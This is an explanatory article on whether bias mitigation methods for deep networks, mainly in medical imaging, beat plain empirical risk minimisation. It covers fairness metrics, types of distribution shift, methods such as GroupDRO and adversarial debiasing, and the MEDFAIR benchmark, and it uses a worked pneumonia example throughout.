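# Do bias mitigation methods make deep learning fairer than plain training, within and across data distributions?

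## What is being compared: plain training, group fairness and two test settings

In *MEDFAIR*, Zong and colleagues (2022) trained more than 7,000 neural networks on ten medical imaging datasets to compare ordinary training with ten other algorithms. Most of these algorithms were designed to make diagnosis equally reliable for patients of different age, sex, race or skin type. None of the ten beat ordinary training by a statistically significant margin, whether the test patients came from the same source as the training data or from a different one.

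Bias mitigation methods are changes to the training data, the training objective or the finished model's outputs that are meant to reduce unfair differences between groups. The characteristic that defines the groups is called the sensitive attribute. In *Bias Mitigation for Machine Learning Classifiers*, Hort, Chen and colleagues (2022) counted 341 publications for tabular data alone (records in rows and columns, such as loan applications). Whether these methods improve on ordinary training depends a good deal on what counts as fairer and where the test data come from, so both need exact definitions.

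### Plain training and the groups it can fail

Suppose a hospital wants a deep network to read chest X-rays for pneumonia. It has $n$ past cases. Case $i$ consists of an image $x_i$, a label $y_i$ (1 for pneumonia, 0 for none) and the patient's group $a_i$, here under 70 or 70 and over. A loss function $\ell$ turns each prediction $h(x_i)$ into a penalty that grows with the error. Empirical risk minimisation (ERM), the technical name for ordinary training, picks the model with the lowest average penalty:

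$$h_{\text{ERM}} = \arg\min_{h \in \mathcal{H}} \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(h(x_i), y_i)$$

where $\mathcal{H}$ is the set of models the network can represent. The group $a_i$ appears nowhere in the formula.

Splitting the average by group shows the difficulty. Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, write the overall risk as a weighted sum,

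$$R(h) = \sum_k \alpha_k R_k(h)$$

where $\alpha_k$ is group $k$'s share of the population and $R_k$ its average loss. A group's errors therefore count in proportion to its size. Take a population with nine younger patients for every older one, and two candidate models. One errs on 5% of the younger patients and 30% of the older, for an average of 7.5%. The other errs on 7% and 15%, for an average of 7.8%. If the loss is the error rate, ERM yields the model that fails 30% of older patients, although the alternative would halve their errors at a cost of two points to everyone else.

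Hashimoto and colleagues give an even simpler case, in which the model is a single number $\theta$. Everyone in one group has the value −1, everyone in the other has +1, and the loss is the squared distance from $\theta$. With equal groups, the best $\theta$ is 0 and both groups have a loss of 1. With nine people in ten at −1, the best $\theta$ moves to −0.8, which leaves the majority with a loss of 0.04 and the minority with 3.24. If the loss is plain distance instead, the best $\theta$ is exactly the larger group's value, however small the majority. They also show that the disparity can grow when a company repeatedly retrains its model on whoever still uses the product. In their simulation, two groups began with equal numbers and similar accuracy, and after 500 rounds almost nobody from one of them was left.

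These examples rely on a model too simple to fit every group well, but deep networks are often flexible enough to do so. Jones, Castro and colleagues (2023) point out in *No Fair Lunch* that these networks often reach almost zero error on their training data, so every group does well there. Groups can still fare differently on new patients. A network trained on few older patients can memorise them without learning what pneumonia generally looks like at that age. A group can also do badly without being small. If pneumonia is harder to see in older lungs, the loss for older patients stays high, and ERM gives up accuracy on other patients to reduce it only when doing so improves the overall average.

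### Four measures of fairness and one worked example

Let $M_a$ be a model's score in group $a$ on some measure, such as accuracy. The fairness gap is the distance between the best-served and worst-served groups, and worst-group performance is the lower of the two scores:

$$\text{Gap} = \max_a M_a - \min_a M_a \qquad\qquad \text{Worst} = \min_a M_a$$

Raising worst-group performance is the aim of max-min fairness, which takes its inspiration from the philosopher John Rawls. Two further criteria look at the model's decisions directly. Demographic parity requires the same rate of positive predictions in every group:

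$$P(h(X)=1 \mid A=a) = P(h(X)=1 \mid A=a') \quad \text{for all } a, a'$$

Equalised odds, which Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, proposed as a replacement for it, requires equality among people with the same true label:

$$P(h(X)=1 \mid Y=y, A=a) = P(h(X)=1 \mid Y=y, A=a') \quad \text{for } y = 0, 1$$

For $y=1$ this probability is the true positive rate (TPR), the share of sick patients whom the model flags. For $y=0$ it is the false positive rate (FPR), the share of healthy patients whom the model flags.

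Suppose the hospital tests its pneumonia model on 1,000 new patients, with these invented results:

| Group | Patients | True positives | False negatives | False positives | True negatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 70 | 800 | 144 | 16 | 32 | 608 |
| 70 and over | 200 | 35 | 15 | 9 | 141 |

Accuracy is (144 + 608) / 800 = 94% for the younger group and (35 + 141) / 200 = 88% for the older, so the fairness gap in accuracy is 6 points and worst-group accuracy is 88%. The model flags (144 + 32) / 800 = 22% of younger patients and (35 + 9) / 200 = 22% of older ones, so demographic parity holds exactly. Equalised odds fails because the true positive rates are 144 / 160 = 90% and 35 / 50 = 70%, a difference of 20 points, and the false positive rates are 32 / 640 = 5% and 9 / 150 = 6%, a difference of 1 point. A benchmark that uses the larger difference would report 20 points, and one that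 averages the two would report 10.5.

So a model can satisfy demographic parity perfectly while missing three in ten older patients with pneumonia and one in ten younger ones. Hardt and colleagues objected to demographic parity because matching percentages can hide such large differences in the quality of decisions. They also pointed out that it rules out a perfect model whenever the outcome is more common in one group. Here 20% of the younger patients and 25% of the older have pneumonia, so a model that made no mistakes would miss parity by 5 points. US employment regulators use a looser rule of thumb, which requires each group's selection rate to be at least four-fifths of the highest group's. The perfect model would only just pass, since 20 is exactly four-fifths of 25. *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification* (2018) describes demographic parity as a stronger version of this rule.

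A useless model can also satisfy equalised odds. One that flags every patient, for example, has true and false positive rates of 100% in both groups. The gap between groups can close because results get worse for the better-served group, which critics call levelling down. So any claim that a method is "fairer" needs each group's scores as well as the gap.

The counts in the table also depend on a threshold, the score above which the model predicts pneumonia. Medical studies often avoid choosing one by reporting the AUC, the probability that the model scores a random positive case above a random negative one. Zong and colleagues judged their algorithms mainly on overall AUC, the AUC gap and worst-group AUC. They describe the AUC gap as in line with the principle behind equalised odds, that scores should not depend on group among patients with the same diagnosis. Scores that satisfy this principle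 give equal AUCs, but groups can also have equal AUCs when it is violated. If a model scored every older patient 0.2 lower than a comparable younger one, the ranking among older patients and their AUC would not change, but a threshold shared by both groups would miss more of their pneumonia cases.

### Where unequal performance comes from

Group size is the most obvious cause. Over 90% of the people in UK Biobank, a large British research collection, have European ancestry. In Fitzpatrick17k, a set of skin photographs that Zong and colleagues used, the two darkest of six skin types make up less than 14% of the images.

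Groups can also differ in how common the outcome is. In HAM10000, another skin image dataset, 5.7% of images from people aged 20 to 40 show a malignant lesion, compared with 32.1% from people over 80. A network can learn to detect signs of age and raise its score for anyone who looks old. This improves its average performance, but causes false alarms among healthy older people and missed cases among younger people.

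The labels can also be wrong, because software assigned them in some of the largest chest X-ray collections and made mistakes. Zhang and colleagues (2022), cited by Zong and colleagues, had a radiologist relabel part of one such collection, CheXpert, and found much more label noise in some groups than in others. A network trained on such labels learns the mistakes, and if the same software produced the test labels, testing will not reveal them.

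A spurious correlation is a pattern that predicts the label in the training data for reasons unrelated to the disease. For example, dermatologists sometimes place markings near a lesion, and a network can learn to recognise the markings. If such a pattern is more common in one group, the errors it causes are also more common in that group.

Finally, cases from some groups are harder to classify, even for people. Lesions stand out less on darker skin, and balancing the data does not change that, so Zong and colleagues suggest better imaging devices and more representative samples. Jones and colleagues argue more generally that a disease that looks different in different groups may not be equally predictable in all of them, so a performance gap alone is weak evidence that the algorithm is at fault.

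Real collections usually contain several of these causes together. For that reason, *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs* (Tan, Hu and Zhang, 2026) compares methods on seven image collections without assigning a cause to each. Benchmark results are harder to interpret when causes are mixed, because a method built to fix one cause is almost always tested on data with several.

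### In-distribution and out-of-distribution tests

An in-distribution (ID) test uses held-out data from the same source as the training data, so images, labels and groups follow the same joint distribution $P(X, Y, A)$ in both. An out-of-distribution (OOD) test uses data from another source, such as a different hospital, state or scanner, where that distribution may differ. For the OOD test in *MEDFAIR*, Zong and colleagues applied the model they had selected on ID data, unchanged, to an unseen dataset. The two pairs of datasets were the chest X-ray collections CheXpert and MIMIC-CXR, and brain scans from 1.5-tesla and 3-tesla MRI machines.

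"Out of distribution" means only that the test data differ from the training data in some way. How they differ matters a lot for fairness, because some measures hold under one kind of change but not another. Suppose the hospital in the worked example passes its pneumonia model to a second hospital.

| Kind of shift | What changes | What stays the same | At the second hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | $P(X)$ | $P(Y \mid X)$ | Staff take more X-rays at the bedside with portable machines, but a given image still means what it meant before |
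| Label shift, or prevalence shift | $P(Y)$ | $P(X \mid Y)$ | An outbreak makes pneumonia more common among all patients |
| Group-specific prevalence shift | $P(Y \mid A)$ | $P(X \mid Y, A)$ | The hospital serves several nursing homes, so pneumonia is more common among older patients only |
| Presentation shift | $P(X \mid Y)$, in one group or in all | Possibly $P(Y)$ | Older patients arrive later in the illness, so their pneumonia looks different on the image |

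*Causal Transfer in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) attributes covariate shift to differences in scanners, imaging protocols and patient populations. The assumption that $P(Y \mid X)$ stays fixed is somewhat idealised in diagnosis, because a new scanner can change what a sick lung looks like. In *Causality matters in medical imaging*, Castro, Walker and Glocker (2019) use the more specific terms "acquisition shift" for a change of equipment or protocol and "population shift" for a change in who the patients are. In their example of both, a team trains a brain tumour model on 3-tesla scans of mostly older patients, and clinics then use it with 1.5-tesla machines on people of other ages.

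Telling the kinds of shift apart matters in practice because they can need different corrections. According to *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI* (2024), lightly recalibrating the outputs can often correct a prevalence shift if nothing else has changed, but corrections designed for a change of scanner fail when the real change is in prevalence. Both kinds of shift can move a model's scores in similar ways, so the scores alone may not show which has happened.

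The group-specific case has the cleanest theory. Asiaee and Aryan (2026), in *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift*, prove that for a fixed model each group's TPR, FPR and AUC stay exactly the same under this shift, and equalised odds with them. Demographic parity has no such protection. If $\pi_a$ is the prevalence in group $a$, the rate of positive predictions is

$$P(h(X)=1 \mid A=a) = \pi_a \, \text{TPR}_a + (1-\pi_a)\, \text{FPR}_a$$

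which moves whenever $\pi_a$ does, unless the model is no better than chance. Suppose prevalence among older patients is 50% at the second hospital instead of 25%, and nothing else differs. Their positive rate becomes 0.5 × 0.70 + 0.5 × 0.06 = 38%, while the younger group stays at 22%. A model with perfect parity at the first hospital is now 16 points short of it. Accuracy also depends on prevalence, as *Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts* (2023) stresses. Among older patients it falls to 82%, so the accuracy gap doubles from 6 points to 12. The differences in TPR and FPR are still 20 points and 1 point. Parity would have survived only if prevalence among the younger patients had risen by about 19 points at the same time; an equal rise of 25 points in both groups would have broken it too.

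A similar distinction applies to a network's internal features. Many mitigation methods aim at representation invariance, which means that these features have the same distribution in every group. *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?* (2026) proves that group-specific prevalence shift preserves invariance among cases with the same label but not over all cases.

The main OOD test in *MEDFAIR* has something close to this shift. In CheXpert, 90.0% of images from White patients and 89.9% of images from non-White patients are labelled unhealthy. In MIMIC-CXR, the figures are 65.2% and 52.0%. Any informative model that met demographic parity on CheXpert would probably fail to meet it on MIMIC-CXR, even if the scanners, the labelling and the appearance of every disease were identical. So when a study reports that fairness "did not transfer", part of the failure may come from the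 fairness measure rather than the training method.

Presentation shift has no such guarantee, because TPR, FPR and AUC can all change. *RadEdit* (2023) calls it manifestation shift, a change in how the prediction target physically appears in the anatomy. The direction of the effect is hard to predict. Late-stage pneumonia may be easier to see, which would raise the older patients' TPR and shrink the gap, or it may look unlike anything in the training data. Labelling habits can also differ between hospitals. If radiologists at the second hospital record pneumonia on fainter evidence, the measured error rates change even though the model's prediction for each image stays the same.

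### An earlier result of the same form

Domain generalisation studies how to train a model on several data sources so that it works on one it has never seen. Two years before *MEDFAIR*, *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) compared ERM with eight specialised algorithms on seven image collections. It tried 20 random settings for each algorithm and repeated the whole study three times, training 45,900 networks in total. When models were chosen using held-out data from the training sources, ERM averaged 67.0% accuracy on the unseen source, and the other eight averaged between 65.5% and 67.2%. No algorithm beat ERM's average by more than one percentage point under any of the three rules tested for choosing models.

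Their ERM also beat the best published results they compared it with. They attributed this to a larger network, stronger data augmentation (random changes to the training images) and careful tuning. They did not think it refuted the earlier papers, because a rival algorithm might improve as much with the same changes.

Domain generalisation closely resembles fairness work, but it deals with an unseen source, while fairness work usually deals with groups known in advance. Some algorithms serve both purposes. GroupDRO, for example, gives more weight to whichever domain or group has the larger errors, and it appears in both benchmarks.

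Later work has mostly reached similar conclusions. In *ERM++*, Teterwak, Saito and colleagues (2023) tuned settings that earlier comparisons had not, such as training length and the network's starting weights, and their improved version of plain training outperformed every specialised method on the same benchmark's datasets. In *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?*, Dong, Li and colleagues (2026) trained 7,402 networks on combinations of video, sound, text and other signals, and concluded that specialised methods bring only marginal gains over ERM. But the gains varied by task. The best method led ERM by about one point in sentiment analysis (66.6% to 65.6%) and by more than eight in diagnosing motor faults (78.2% to 69.9%).

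## How bias mitigation methods change training

Each specialised method in these comparisons keeps most of ordinary training and changes one part. Some change which cases the network sees or how much each case counts. Others add a term to the loss, retrain a single layer, or leave the network unchanged and adjust its decisions after training. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, group the methods they tested by the problem each one addresses. Resampling and GroupDRO counter underrepresentation, adversarial methods remove group information from the network's features, and weight averaging is meant to improve generalisation of any kind.

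This section uses the pneumonia model as its example throughout. Suppose the hospital's training set has the same make-up as the 1,000 test patients above, so 160 of 800 younger patients and 50 of 200 older ones have pneumonia.

### Resampling and reweighting

The simplest methods correct for group size. Reweighting multiplies each case's loss by a weight that depends on the group:

$$\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_{a_i}\, \ell(h_\theta(x_i), y_i)$$

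The usual weight is one divided by the group's share of the data, here 1 / 0.8 = 1.25 for younger patients and 1 / 0.2 = 5 for older ones. Both groups then contribute equally to the total. Resampling reaches the same balance by drawing each group equally often during training, so each older patient's image appears four times as often as each younger patient's. In the earlier comparison, ERM ranked a model with error rates of 5% and 30% above one with 7% and 15%. Equal weights reverse that ranking, because the averages become 17.5% and 11%.

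The effect of balancing depends on which groups the hospital balances. If it balances age alone, pneumonia remains more common among the older patients in the training data, and the network can still raise its score for anyone who looks old. If it balances all four combinations of age and diagnosis, age no longer predicts pneumonia in the training data. This also creates an artificial prevalence of 50%, so the hospital has to recalibrate the scores before reading them as probabilities.

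Two methods in the benchmark by Tan and colleagues choose cases more selectively. For each diagnosis in turn, Bias Mimicking drops cases from the other diagnoses until all have the same mix of groups. Fair influential sampling (FIS) estimates how much each candidate case would help accuracy and fairness on a small validation set, then adds the most useful ones. It needs group labels only for the validation set.

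Fixed weights emphasize each group in proportion to its rarity, but rarer groups are not always harder to learn.

### GroupDRO: minimising the worst group's loss

Group distributionally robust optimisation (GroupDRO) sets the weights by each group's current loss instead of its size. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, replace ERM's average with a maximum:

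$$\min_\theta \; \max_a R_a(\theta) \;=\; \min_\theta \; \max_{q} \sum_a q_a R_a(\theta)$$

Here $R_a$ is the average training loss in group $a$, and the weights $q_a$ are non-negative and sum to one. The two forms are equal because the largest weighted average puts all its weight on the worst group. Jumping straight to that group at every step makes training unstable, so the algorithm moves the weights gradually. On each batch of data it first updates them,

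$$q_a \leftarrow \frac{q_a \exp(\eta_q R_a)}{\sum_b q_b \exp(\eta_q R_b)}$$

and then takes an ordinary gradient step on $\sum_a q_a R_a(\theta)$. The step size $\eta_q$ sets how fast weight flows to the group with the higher loss.

Suppose the current loss is 0.2 for younger patients and 0.8 for older ones, both group weights start at 0.5, and $\eta_q$ is 0.5. The younger group's weight becomes 0.5 × exp(0.1) = 0.553 and the older group's becomes 0.5 × exp(0.4) = 0.746. Dividing both by their sum, 1.298, gives 0.426 and 0.574. The new objective is 0.426 × 0.2 + 0.574 × 0.8 = 0.54. ERM would weight these losses by group size, 0.8 for younger patients and 0.2 for older ones, giving an objective of 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.32.

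| | Weight on younger | Weight on older | Objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.32 |
| GroupDRO, before the update | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| GroupDRO, after one update | 0.43 | 0.57 | 0.54 |
| GroupDRO, after ten updates with the same losses | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.77 |
| Worst group only | 0 | 1 | 0.80 |

The model is the same in every row of the table, so the objective rises only because the group weights change. Older patients now have nearly three times the influence on the next gradient step that they have under ERM. In real training, their loss would start to fall, and the weights would move back if it dropped below the younger group's. With $\eta_q$ at 0.01, the shift that took ten updates here would take 500.

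GroupDRO can reach solutions that reweighting cannot, but only when the loss is not convex (roughly, not bowl-shaped), as in deep networks. Sagawa and colleagues prove that for convex losses, some fixed set of weights leads to the same solution as GroupDRO. For non-convex losses, they construct an example with two data points in which GroupDRO's solution has a worst-case loss of 0.6 and every choice of fixed weights gives a worst-case loss of 1.0.

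Both approaches run into difficulty with deep networks, which often fit their training data so well that almost no loss is left to reweight. Sagawa and colleagues showed this with a network that predicts hair colour from celebrity photographs, where blond men are the rarest group (1,387 of 162,770 images). With standard settings, ERM and GroupDRO both fitted the training data almost perfectly, and both scored 41.1% on the worst group in the test photographs. They then raised the penalty on large network weights a thousandfold, so that neither method could fit all the training data. GroupDRO's worst-group accuracy rose to 86.7%, while ERM's fell to 37.8% because its average accuracy stayed high at the expense of the rare group. Strong regularisation (any restraint on how closely the network fits its training data) is therefore part of the method, and stopping training early can have the same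 effect.

Another option is to add $C/\sqrt{n_a}$ to each group's loss, where $n_a$ is the group's size, because models tend to do worse on new cases than on training cases when a group is small. With $C$ = 2, the hospital would add 0.07 for younger patients and 0.14 for older ones. None of this helps if the older patients' loss is high because their labels are wrong. GroupDRO would keep moving weight towards errors that a better model cannot remove.

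### Adversarial removal of group information

A network that can recognise age may use it as a shortcut to the diagnosis. Adversarial methods aim to prevent age from being predicted from the network's features, so they are better suited to addressing spurious correlations than shortages of data.

The standard technique comes from Ganin, Ustinova and colleagues (2015), in *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks*. They designed DANN, as the method is known, to carry a model from one data source to another, and fairness work puts groups in the place of sources. The network has three parts. A feature extractor $f$ turns the image into a list of numbers, a label predictor $g$ reads the diagnosis from them, and a group predictor $d$, the adversary, reads the group from them. Training looks for a balance point of

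$$\min_{f,\,g} \; \max_{d} \; L_Y(g \circ f) - \lambda L_A(d \circ f)$$

where $L_Y$ is the error on diagnoses and $L_A$ the error on groups. The adversary learns to predict age as well as it can, while the feature extractor learns to make that prediction fail.

A gradient reversal layer does this within ordinary training. It sits between $f$ and $d$, passes features forward unchanged, and flips the sign of the gradient during backpropagation. Suppose that raising one weight in the feature extractor increases the diagnosis loss at a rate of 0.3 and the group loss at a rate of 0.5. ERM uses only the diagnosis gradient, so it lowers the weight. With $\lambda$ = 1, the combined gradient is 0.3 − 0.5 = −0.2, so training raises the weight, which makes the diagnosis a little worse and the patient's age harder to detect. With $\lambda$ = 0.1, the combined gradient is 0.3 − 0.05 = 0.25, so training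 lowers the weight, as ERM does.

LAFTR, which Madras, Creager and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Adversarially Fair and Transferable Representations*, designed for fairness from the start, ties the adversary to a particular fairness measure. Its objective is

$$\min_{f,\,g,\,k} \; \max_{d} \; \alpha L_C + \beta L_{Dec} + \gamma L_{Adv}$$

$L_C$ is the classification loss, and $L_{Dec}$ measures how well an optional decoder $k$ can rebuild the input from the features. $\gamma$ sets the weight of the fairness term. For demographic parity, $L_{Adv}$ is the adversary's accuracy in one group plus its accuracy in the other, minus one, so it is 0 when the adversary guesses and 1 when it always identifies the group correctly.

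This choice guarantees that the demographic parity gap of any classifier that uses the features is no larger than the best possible adversary's score. Suppose a model flags 38% of older patients and 22% of younger ones, a gap of 16 points. An adversary could use this model by guessing "older" whenever it flags a patient and "younger" otherwise. It would be right for 38% of the older group and 78% of the younger, which scores 0.38 + 0.78 − 1 = 0.16. The best adversary must do at least as well, so if it scores only 0.05, no classifier built on those features can have a gap above 5 points. For equalised odds, Madras and colleagues also give the adversary the true label and average its errors within each combination of group and label. The limit holds only for the best adversary, and a poorly trained one will make the features look fairer than they are.

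The original LAFTR alternates between updating the main network and updating the adversary. *FFB* (Han, Chi and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark of methods that act during training, instead uses gradient reversal for its adversarial methods because it makes training more stable.

Hiding age completely is a problem when the disease is more common at some ages. Since 20% of the younger patients and 25% of the older ones have pneumonia, even features that showed nothing but the disease would differ between the groups, and DANN would push to blur them. Li, Tian and colleagues (2018), in *Deep Domain Generalization via Conditional Invariant Adversarial Networks*, get around this by matching features among cases with the same label. Their method, CDANN, trains one adversary on the sick patients and another on the healthy, and minimises

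$$L_Y + \lambda \Big( \sum_y V_y + V_{\text{norm}} \Big)$$

where $V_y$ measures how well the adversary for label $y$ identifies the group. With only 50 older patients who have pneumonia, an adversary for the sick can easily overfit. So $V_{\text{norm}}$ adds a third adversary that sees everyone, with weights that make each diagnosis count for half of each group. At the hospital those weights are 800 / (2 × 160) = 2.5 for sick younger patients and 0.625 for healthy ones, against 2 and 0.67 in the older group.

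The benchmarks include several related methods. *Transferring Fairness under Distribution Shifts via Fair Consistency Regularization* (2022) describes CFair, which also uses one adversary per label and scores each by its balanced error rate, the average of its error rates in the two groups. *MEDFAIR* includes three more. LNL (Learning Not to Learn) reduces the mutual information between the features and the group, which measures how much one reveals about the other. EnD pulls together the features of patients who have the same diagnosis but belong to different groups, and pushes apart the features of patients who belong to the same group but have different diagnoses. ODR splits the features into a part for the diagnosis and a part for the group, and keeps the two at right angles.

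### Penalties on gaps and on dependence

Adversarial training can be unstable because two networks learn against each other. A more direct route is to measure the unfairness in each batch and add it to the loss. If $s(x)$ is the model's score for a patient, the penalty for demographic parity gives

$$\min_\theta \; L(\theta) + \lambda \left| \frac{1}{n_0} \sum_{i:\,a_i=0} s(x_i) - \frac{1}{n_1} \sum_{i:\,a_i=1} s(x_i) \right|$$

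This appears in benchmarks as GapReg or DiffDP. The version for equalised odds computes the same difference separately among sick and healthy patients, and the version for equal opportunity, a looser criterion, computes it only among the sick. All of them use scores because a yes-or-no decision does not change smoothly with the network's weights, so it gives no gradient to train on. Setting $\lambda$ to 0 gives ERM.

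The penalty acts on a difference in scores whatever its cause, whereas resampling targets one cause of bias. The penalty shrinks equally whether the higher group's scores fall or the lower group's rise. It is also noisy when groups are small. A batch of 64 patients from the hospital would contain about 13 older patients, only three of them with pneumonia, so the measured gap among patients with pneumonia would depend on just three older people.

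Closing the gap on training patients may not close it on new ones. Chuang and Mroueh's *Fair Mixup* (2021), which benchmarks usually cite for GapReg, addresses this by blending cases from the two groups in varying proportions to form a path from one group to the other. It then penalizes changes in the average prediction anywhere along that path. *Who's the (Multi-)Fairest of Them All* (2024) points out that the blended cases fall between the two groups and belong to neither.

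Equal averages can also hide a large difference. Imagine that every younger patient scores 0.5, while half the older patients score 0.1 and half 0.9. Both averages are 0.5 and the gap penalty is zero, yet a threshold of 0.6 flags half the older patients and none of the younger. The Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC) can pick this up because it measures dependence of any form. For a batch of $n$ patients its usual estimate is

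$$\text{HSIC} = \frac{1}{(n-1)^2}\, \text{tr}(K H L H)$$

where $K$ records how similar each pair of patients' scores are, $L$ records whether each pair shares a group, and $H$ subtracts the averages. The result is large when the pattern of similar scores follows the pattern of shared groups. Training minimises $L(\theta) + \lambda\,\text{HSIC}$. How much it detects depends on the measure of similarity. If that is simply the product of two scores, HSIC for two groups reduces to a multiple of the squared gap in averages, and the example above would slip through again. A Gaussian measure, which depends on the distance between scores, catches it.

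Two other penalties work on the same principle. Prejudice Remover (PRemover) penalises the mutual information between predictions and group membership. MCDP penalises the largest difference between the two groups' score distributions.

### Separate heads, contrastive features and a new last layer

The methods so far give every group the same classifier. If pneumonia looks different in older lungs, a single rule may suit neither group well. Group-specific heads (DomainInd in *MEDFAIR*, and the decoupled classifier in Tan and colleagues' benchmark) share one feature extractor but train a separate final classifier for each group:

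$$\min_{f,\,g_0,\,g_1} \; \frac{1}{n} \sum_i \ell\big(g_{a_i}(f(x_i)),\, y_i\big)$$

Each head can learn the prevalence and signs of disease in its own group. This flexibility leaves each head with less training data, and the head for older patients learns from only 200 people. At prediction time, the hospital must either know which head to use or combine the outputs of all of them. The training objective does not push the groups' results closer together.

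FSCL (fair supervised contrastive learning) works on the features instead. Contrastive learning takes one case, the anchor, and pulls its features $z_i$ towards those of similar cases and away from those of dissimilar ones. In the ordinary supervised form, similar means having the same label. But if sick patients tend to be older, the network can separate sick from healthy partly by separating old from young. FSCL closes off that route through its choice of comparisons:

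$$L_i = -\frac{1}{|P(i)|} \sum_{p \in P(i)} \log \frac{\exp(z_i \cdot z_p / \tau)}{\sum_{k \in N(i)} \exp(z_i \cdot z_k / \tau)}$$

$P(i)$ contains the cases with the same label as the anchor, and $N(i)$ contains the cases with a different label but the same group. Training therefore pushes the features of an older patient with pneumonia away only from those of healthy older patients, so signs of age don't help to tell them apart. The temperature $\tau$ sets how heavily the loss weights the closest comparisons. A second stage freezes the features and trains a classifier on them.

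DFR (deep feature reweighting) makes the opposite assumption, that ERM's features are already good enough. On this view, a network that relies on a shortcut has usually learned the real signs of disease too, but its last layer gives them too little weight. DFR therefore trains with ERM, freezes everything except the last layer, and refits that layer on a small held-out set with equal numbers from every combination of group and label. A held-out set like the hospital's would yield 50 patients from each of the four combinations, because only 50 older patients have pneumonia. ResNet-50, a common image network, passes 2,048 features to its last layer, so DFR would have to fit 2,048 weights using 200 patients. It handles this by penalising large weights, which sets most of them to zero, and by averaging over several balanced draws. DFR cannot help if the network never learned the relevant features.

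### Thresholds chosen after training

The intervention that requires the least work leaves the network unchanged and sets a different decision threshold for each group. In the earlier example, where a model scored every older patient 0.2 too low, a threshold of 0.5 for younger patients and 0.3 for older ones would remove the difference. Hardt, Price and Srebro proposed adjustments of this kind in the paper that introduced equalised odds.

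Separate thresholds are a less complete remedy when the model ranks one group's patients less accurately. Lowering the older patients' threshold might raise their true positive rate from 70% to 90%, but it would also raise their false positive rate, perhaps from 6% to 15%. One threshold per group can equalize either rate across groups, but equalizing both generally requires randomizing some decisions and giving the better-served group error rates that the other group can also reach. Changing thresholds doesn't change any group's AUC, so the effect doesn't show up in benchmarks that compare methods by AUC.

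OxonFair, a toolkit in Tan and colleagues' comparison, uses validation data to find the decision thresholds that maximise a chosen measure of performance while keeping a chosen fairness gap below a limit. For images, it can train a second output that predicts the patient's group, so a hospital does not have to supply group information such as age when it uses the model.

### General-purpose methods

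Benchmarks also include techniques that ignore groups, because a network that generalises better may improve most where it was weakest. Comparing specialised algorithms with these techniques also shows whether they achieve anything that better training in general would not.

Weight averaging and sharpness-aware minimisation both look for flat regions of the loss, where small changes to the network's weights do little harm. SWAD (stochastic weight averaging densely) averages the weights from every training step between the point where validation loss stops improving and the point where it begins to rise. Yang and colleagues use a simpler moving average, $\bar\theta \leftarrow \beta\bar\theta + (1-\beta)\theta$, which with $\beta$ = 0.99 covers roughly the last hundred steps. Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) builds flatness into the objective:

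$$\min_\theta \; \max_{\|\epsilon\| \le \rho} L(\theta + \epsilon)$$

At each step, sharpness-aware minimization moves the weights a distance $\rho$ in the direction that increases the loss fastest, computes the gradient there, and applies that gradient to the original weights. This takes two gradient computations per step instead of one.

For each image, RandAugment picks a few operations at random from a fixed list, such as rotation, shearing or a change of contrast, and applies them all at the same strength. The network cannot memorise an image that looks different every time, which should help most with groups that have few images. Mixup blends two random images and their labels in the same proportion, without regard to group.

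### What each method requires

Needing group labels can be a practical obstacle, because hospitals may not record race or skin type, or may not want a model to use them.

| Method | Group labels in training | Group at prediction | What controls its strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resampling, reweighting | Yes | No | How far the weights move from group shares towards equality |
| GroupDRO | Yes | No | Step size $\eta_q$, adjustment $C$, regularisation |
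| DANN, CDANN | Yes | No | $\lambda$ |
| LAFTR | Yes | Only if the designer feeds it to the encoder | $\gamma$, relative to $\alpha$ |
| GapReg, HSIC | Yes | No | $\lambda$ |
| Group-specific heads | Yes | Yes, unless the heads are combined | No dial; the choice of which layers to share |
| FSCL | Yes | No | No separate fairness dial; temperature $\tau$ |
| DFR | Only for the last layer's data | No | Penalty on the last layer, size of the balanced set |
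| Group-specific thresholds | Only for validation data | Yes, or a predicted group | The largest gap allowed |
| SWAD, moving average | No | No | Length of the averaging window |
| SAM | No | No | Radius $\rho$ |
| RandAugment | No | No | Number and strength of the operations |

Even with the methods in the last three rows, a hospital needs group labels on its validation data if it wants to choose among differently tuned models by how well they perform for the worst-off group.

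## The view that well-tuned plain training does as well

On this view, specialised methods do not reliably improve fairness over equally well-tuned plain training across the range of data a practitioner might meet. A hospital that wants its pneumonia model to serve older and younger patients equally well should therefore put its effort into ordinary training, with good starting weights, a thorough search over training settings, and a final choice among candidate models that takes each group's score into account. Holders of this view do not think plain training is fair, and *MEDFAIR* and Tan and colleagues both found gaps between groups in plainly trained models. Because a method can win on one dataset without being reliable across others, the evidence has to come from many datasets.

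### MEDFAIR's comparison

Before *MEDFAIR*, papers on bias mitigation tended to test each new method on a different handful of datasets, and many used small models on tabular data. Zong and colleagues paired medical imaging datasets with sensitive attributes in 18 test settings, such as skin images split by age or chest X-rays split by race. The datasets ranged from 370,955 chest X-rays to a few hundred eye, lung or brain scans. Every algorithm had 20 search runs for each setting to find its best configuration, and the final scores are averages over three random seeds. All the algorithms used ResNet-18, a small network.

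For every algorithm, including ERM, the researchers selected the model on the Pareto front with the best worst-group AUC on validation data. The "plain training" in this comparison therefore used group information to select the model, though not to train it, and that selection alone significantly raised ERM's worst-group AUC.

Because an AUC of 85 may be poor on one dataset and excellent on another, the team ranked the eleven algorithms from 1 (best) to 11 in each setting and averaged the ranks. They used the Friedman test to check whether the average ranks differed by more than chance would explain, and the Nemenyi test to find which pairs differed significantly.

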